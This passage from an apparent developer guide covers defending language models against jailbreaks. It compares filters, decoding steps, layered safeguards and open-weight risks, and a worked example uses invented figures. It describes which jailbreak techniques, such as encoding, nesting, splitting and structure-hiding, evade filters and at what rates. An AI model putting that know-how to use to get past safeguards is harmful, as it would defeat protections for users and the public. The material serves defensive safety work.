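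To measure how much effort later attackers need, the developer can give a second tester a working jailbreak and see how long they take to adapt it to a new request. If the first tester needed 100 hours and the second needs ten minutes, the defence has mainly delayed the first success. That delay is still useful if the developer can find and fix the jailbreak before it spreads, so an evaluation should include the time needed to fix a jailbreak as well as the time needed to create one.

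Developers also need to check the model's answers, because a disguise that gets past the filters can make the model's help worse. Anthropic's researchers found this with Claude Opus 4 in their later work on Constitutional Classifiers. A developer can ask experts to judge whether the answers would advance a harmful project, and whether another model would give equally good help without a jailbreak.

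## Choosing and combining fixes

Once a developer has confirmed that several reports share a technique, five questions help to choose the first fix:

1. Can the current filter see the harm? If so, retrain it on varied examples. If not, change what it reads before collecting more examples.
2. Does the technique have common harmless uses? If so, don't block the technique itself, and put harmless requests in the same form into the training and test data.
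3. Would the request be acceptable from a verified person? If so, consider verified access before training the model to refuse everyone.
4. How severe is the harm? If one success could do serious damage, block broadly at once and narrow the block later. Otherwise, wait for the narrower fix.
5. Does the developer still control the model? If people run the weights on their own machines, filters and access rules don't bind them.

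A developer planning to release a model's weights should first work out what it will still control after release, because losing control rules out most of the fixes.

### What the filter can see

Some filters miss harmful requests because they can't read the format the requests arrive in. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests as text and then as pictures of the same text. Two text-only filters blocked 100 and 81 of the text versions but none of the pictures. A filter that also reads images blocked 99 of each. The text-only filters also let through every harmless picture, so training them on more text would not have helped.

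Filter failures on encoded text are harder to diagnose, because the filter receives the characters but may not recover their meaning. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two open-weight filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a linear probe on each filter's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain English, then applied it to encoded versions. If the probe detects the harm but the filter passes the prompt, further training may teach the filter to use that information. If the filter never recovered the meaning, it needs a decoder or a more capable underlying model.

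With invisible characters inserted between the letters, about 8 in 100 attacks got past Llama Guard and 7 in 100 got past WildGuard even though the probe detected the harm. On true ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 in 100, and the probe could not establish whether the filters had decoded the text. The probe gave reliable readings on at most four of 19 encodings, so most developers will need a simpler check. They can decode the attack by hand and submit the plain version to the filter. If the filter blocks it, adding a decoding step should help, whether the filter had failed to decode the attack or had detected the harm and let it through.

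The check also needs to include harmless prompts, because the block rate on harmful prompts alone can make a filter look more effective than it is. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts written with extra marks on the letters, but it also blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts on the same topics in ordinary text.

### When the developer has released the weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers can ship filters with an open-weight model, but users can trivially disable them. Access rules don't work either, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, because anyone can already obtain the weights. Developers also lose the ability to spot new attacks because, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), they can't monitor how people use the model or trace misuse to its source.

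That leaves training before release, which users can undo by fine-tuning the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says many users will lack the skill or motive to do this, but highly motivated attackers will have both. It adds that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a company that releases the weights of a model similar to its commercial one may make both easier to attack.

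A developer can't recall a model's open weights if a serious jailbreak appears later. The most important decision therefore comes before release, when the developer can still remove a dangerous ability or keep the weights private. After release, a company that hosts the model for customers can filter its own service.

### First remedies by technique

For models that the developer still controls, these are reasonable places to start:

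| Technique | First remedy to try | Harmless users most likely to be affected | Variant most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | Retrain the filter on several kinds of story, with matching harmless fiction | Novelists, game designers | A new kind of story, or role play combined with another technique |
| Encoding and translation | Decode or translate the text before filtering | Programmers, speakers of less common languages | An encoding or language the decoder doesn't handle |
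| Nesting | Filter the response together with the prompt | Programmers, people completing forms and templates | An unfamiliar document format |
| Gradual escalation | Score the whole conversation as well as the latest message | Students and researchers, whose questions naturally become more specific | Steps spread over separate conversations |
| Many examples | Shorten or clean long runs of sample dialogue before the model reads them | Developers who teach a model a task by example | Fewer examples, or examples in another form |
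| Splitting | Filter the prompt and response together, and look for patterns across the account | Security teams, who divide work into small tasks | Pieces sent to different models |

There is least evidence about defences against gradual escalation, since most studies test single prompts. Reading whole conversations also takes more computation, and *SoK* (2025) points out that evaluations of filters often leave this out.

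The priorities also depend on the model. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found that well-known role-play prompts worked for at most 1% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than asking plainly. Their best method of hiding a request inside another structure worked for 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4. They allowed 36 attempts per hidden request and only five per role-play request, but asking plainly worked for 8% or less even with 36 attempts. A developer of a similar model would probably gain more from defending against requests hidden this way than from adding another filter for old role-play prompts.

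### Encoded text from start to finish

The figures in this example are invented, except where a study is named. Each day, a service receives 20,000 harmless requests that contain encoded text, mostly from programmers, and 50 attacks that use encoding. Its filter catches 96% of the attacks if staff first decode them by hand, but only 5% when they are still encoded.

On the first day, the developer adds an emergency rule that blocks most prompts asking the model to decode text and act on it. The filter and the rule together catch 90% of the attacks. The developer then tests the rule on 1,000 harmless prompts from programmers, including encoded images, configuration files and log entries. It blocks 300 of them, and at that rate it would block 6,000 a day. The rule can't exempt prompts on harmless subjects because it is applied without decoding the text.

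Real detectors also make mistakes on programmers' files. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a system that checks instruction files for coding agents. The system wrongly flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files, about 13 of them because of encoded text in code examples and technical documentation.

By the third day, the developer has a filter that decodes text before judging it. Yang, Fu and colleagues built a filter like this around Llama Guard in *DecipherGuard* (2025). Their filter reverses a common encoding, translates Zulu and tries every shift of a simple alphabet cipher until the result looks like English. They also trained a small set of added weights on ten kinds of jailbreak, which took 58 minutes. The share of attacks caught rose from 2.6% to 98.7% for the common encoding, from 4.8% to 84.9% for the cipher and from 32.7% to 76.3% for Zulu.

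Across all ten techniques, decoding alone raised the catch rate from 57.7% to 76.2%, training alone raised it to 92.3%, and the two together raised it to 94.1%. Training looks better partly because the test used the same ten techniques as the training. False positives rose from 0.13% to 1.12%, but the harmless prompts were all in plain English, so these rates don't cover harmless encoded text. Yang and colleagues trained only on attacks, and the same mistake made Akhi's filter block nearly all harmless encoded text. A developer who copies the method should add harmless encoded examples to the training data.

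The developer in the example does so. The new filter misses 20% of attacks in held-out encodings and blocks 20 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. With so few blocks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. A few weeks later, the developer also retrains the model to apply its usual rules to whatever it decodes:

| Safeguards in place (invented figures) | Attacks the filter misses | Share of those that get a harmful answer | Attack success rate | Harmless encoded requests turned away per day |
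|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original filter | 95% | 60% | 57% | 20 |
| Original filter and emergency rule | 10% | 60% | 6% | 6,000 |
| Decoding filter | 20% | 60% | 12% | 400 |
| Decoding filter and retrained model | 20% | 25% | 5% | 600 |

If the developer drops the emergency rule as soon as the decoding filter is ready, the system turns away 5,600 fewer harmless requests a day, but the attack success rate doubles from 6% to 12%. At 50 attacks a day, that means three more successes. Keeping the rule is worthwhile only if one successful attack does more damage than about 1,900 wrongly blocked requests. The developer might well keep it if the attacks seek help with weapons, but should drop it at once if they seek rude jokes.

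After retraining, the developer can drop the rule without that sacrifice, because attack success is 5% without it. The developer should first confirm this result with adaptive attackers and check that every model version still in service has had the new training. For a few weeks afterwards, the rule can keep recording what it would have blocked, so that the developer can restore it quickly if attacks return.

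The developer has to measure the 25% in the last row on attacks that got past the filter, since those may also be the most likely to work on the model.

### What a second layer adds

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the second layer instead misses half of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 5%. That is half as many as one layer misses alone, but five times as many as two layers with independent errors would miss.

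Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of prompts that each layer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses on the same prompts. If each layer misses 10%, both miss 1% of prompts when r is 0 and 5% when r is about 0.44.

False positives also add up. If two layers each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block between 1% and 2%, depending on how many of those requests are the same. Layers whose errors overlap less therefore catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

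Layers can also change each other's behaviour. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model, and tested them on 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When they ran the safeguards one at a time, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. All seven together led to refusals on 83, including 23 that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards alter the prompt or the instructions before the model answers, so the other layers no longer process the same exchange.

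The combined system also stopped fewer attacks than the separate tests suggested. The strongest safeguard was a filter based on Llama Guard. When the other six were tested separately, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of them. When the attacker targeted those six together, 57% got through, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

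Random variation between attack runs probably explains part of the gap between 47% and 57%. With no safeguards in place, one run of the attack succeeded on about 74% of the requests, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. By the formula above, two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of the requests. Counting only the requests on which the attack succeeds in every separate test therefore makes a system look safer even if its layers do nothing, so developers should attack the assembled system instead.

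Luo and Han tested combinations drawn from 15 defences and got much better results than Alotaibi and Ahmed. Two prompt filters and two response filters cut attack success by an average of 94.6%. Adding a third response filter and a step that modifies the prompt raised the reduction to 97.4%, but the added delay grew from about half a second to more than two seconds per response. The attacks were chosen because they worked on models without added defences, and they did not adapt to the filters, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

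Adding more layers was not always better. On two newer models, the larger combinations blocked 7.2% to 8.0% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A pair of prompt filters, one of them tiny, blocked 1.2% of these prompts and still cut attack success by 85% to 90%, but it lowered overall response quality more than the larger combinations did.

### Which safeguards fail together

Some pairs of defenses share an obvious weakness. Two text-only filters both miss jailbreaks in pictures, and they count as only one layer against ordinary text. Text filters trained on the same data also tend to make similar mistakes, while Anthropic found less overlap between the mistakes of a probe and a text filter. Self-assessment may fail along with the model's refusals, since the same jailbreak can affect both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively finds that many safety techniques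 share ways of failing, but its analysis is theoretical and can't show how often a particular pair would fail together.

Overlap between safeguards is difficult to measure. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the Llama Guard filter. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguards correlated at 0.62, so most of the association came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore does not show that any pair overlaps especially badly.

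Two of the safeguards, one that looks for improbable text and one that reads an early layer of the model, had a correlation of 1 on the same 800 attack prompts, but neither blocked any of them. Before comparing two safeguards, the developer should check that each blocks at least some attacks that would otherwise succeed.

The result also depends on the attacker. Llama Guard let through 3% of attacks built by recombining stock sentences, but 19% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look harmless. The second attacker tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. A developer who tested only the first kind of attack might have decided that the filter needed no second layer.

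A developer can measure what a filter contributes by counting its blocks separately from the model's refusals. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests with encoded text, a filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 attacks and the model refused another 34 to 44. When the researchers showed the filter the original requests instead of the encoded ones, it blocked 98. An evaluator who made that substitution by mistake would overestimate how well the filter stops encoded attacks. The developer also has to run the attacks without the filter, because the model might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway.

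### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

Developers who run many models can't design and test a defence for each one. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried choosing a defence for one model from how similar models responded. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The distance between two models is:

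D = √((1/m) × Σⱼ |aⱼ − bⱼ|²)

Here m is the number of prompts, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the lists for the two models' average responses to prompt j. Models that respond alike have a small D.

The defence placed a single example of an attack followed by a refusal before every prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers tried 220 such examples and kept the one that stopped the most attacks. For other models, they used a simplified map of the distances between models to find a nearby one, then reused the example chosen for it.

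Choosing by similarity lowered attack success by 32.7 percentage points on 30 models, compared with 28.6 for an example borrowed from another model by the same provider. Those figures come from a scoring method that looks for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers, the advantage shrank from 4.1 points to 0.9, so choosing by similarity seems to help only a little.

The possible saving in work is larger. In a smaller comparison on 15 models, preparing examples for three well-chosen models gave at least 93% of the benefit of preparing them for all 23. The responses also helped to predict which models most needed a defence. With 10 prompts per model, the method identified the most vulnerable quarter with an average precision of 0.84, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Harmless prompts were about as informative as harmful ones, so a developer could do some of this screening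 without asking for anything dangerous.

The defence itself was poor. With the chosen example in place, the models' compliance with harmless prompts fell from 73% to 41%. On new attacks, harmful answers fell by about as much as refusals of harmless prompts rose, so the example mostly made the models refuse more of everything. Helm and colleagues suggest combining their selection method with defences that preserve helpfulness, but they have not yet tested the combination.

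Filters that read only the prompt are easier to share between models. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, three such filters each blocked the same share of attacks on Vicuna as on Llama 2, because their decisions don't depend on the model. One of their probes, by contrast, blocked none of the stock-sentence attacks on Vicuna but 49% on Llama 2. Even a shared filter needs to be tested again on each model, because the attacks it misses may fail against one model and succeed against another.
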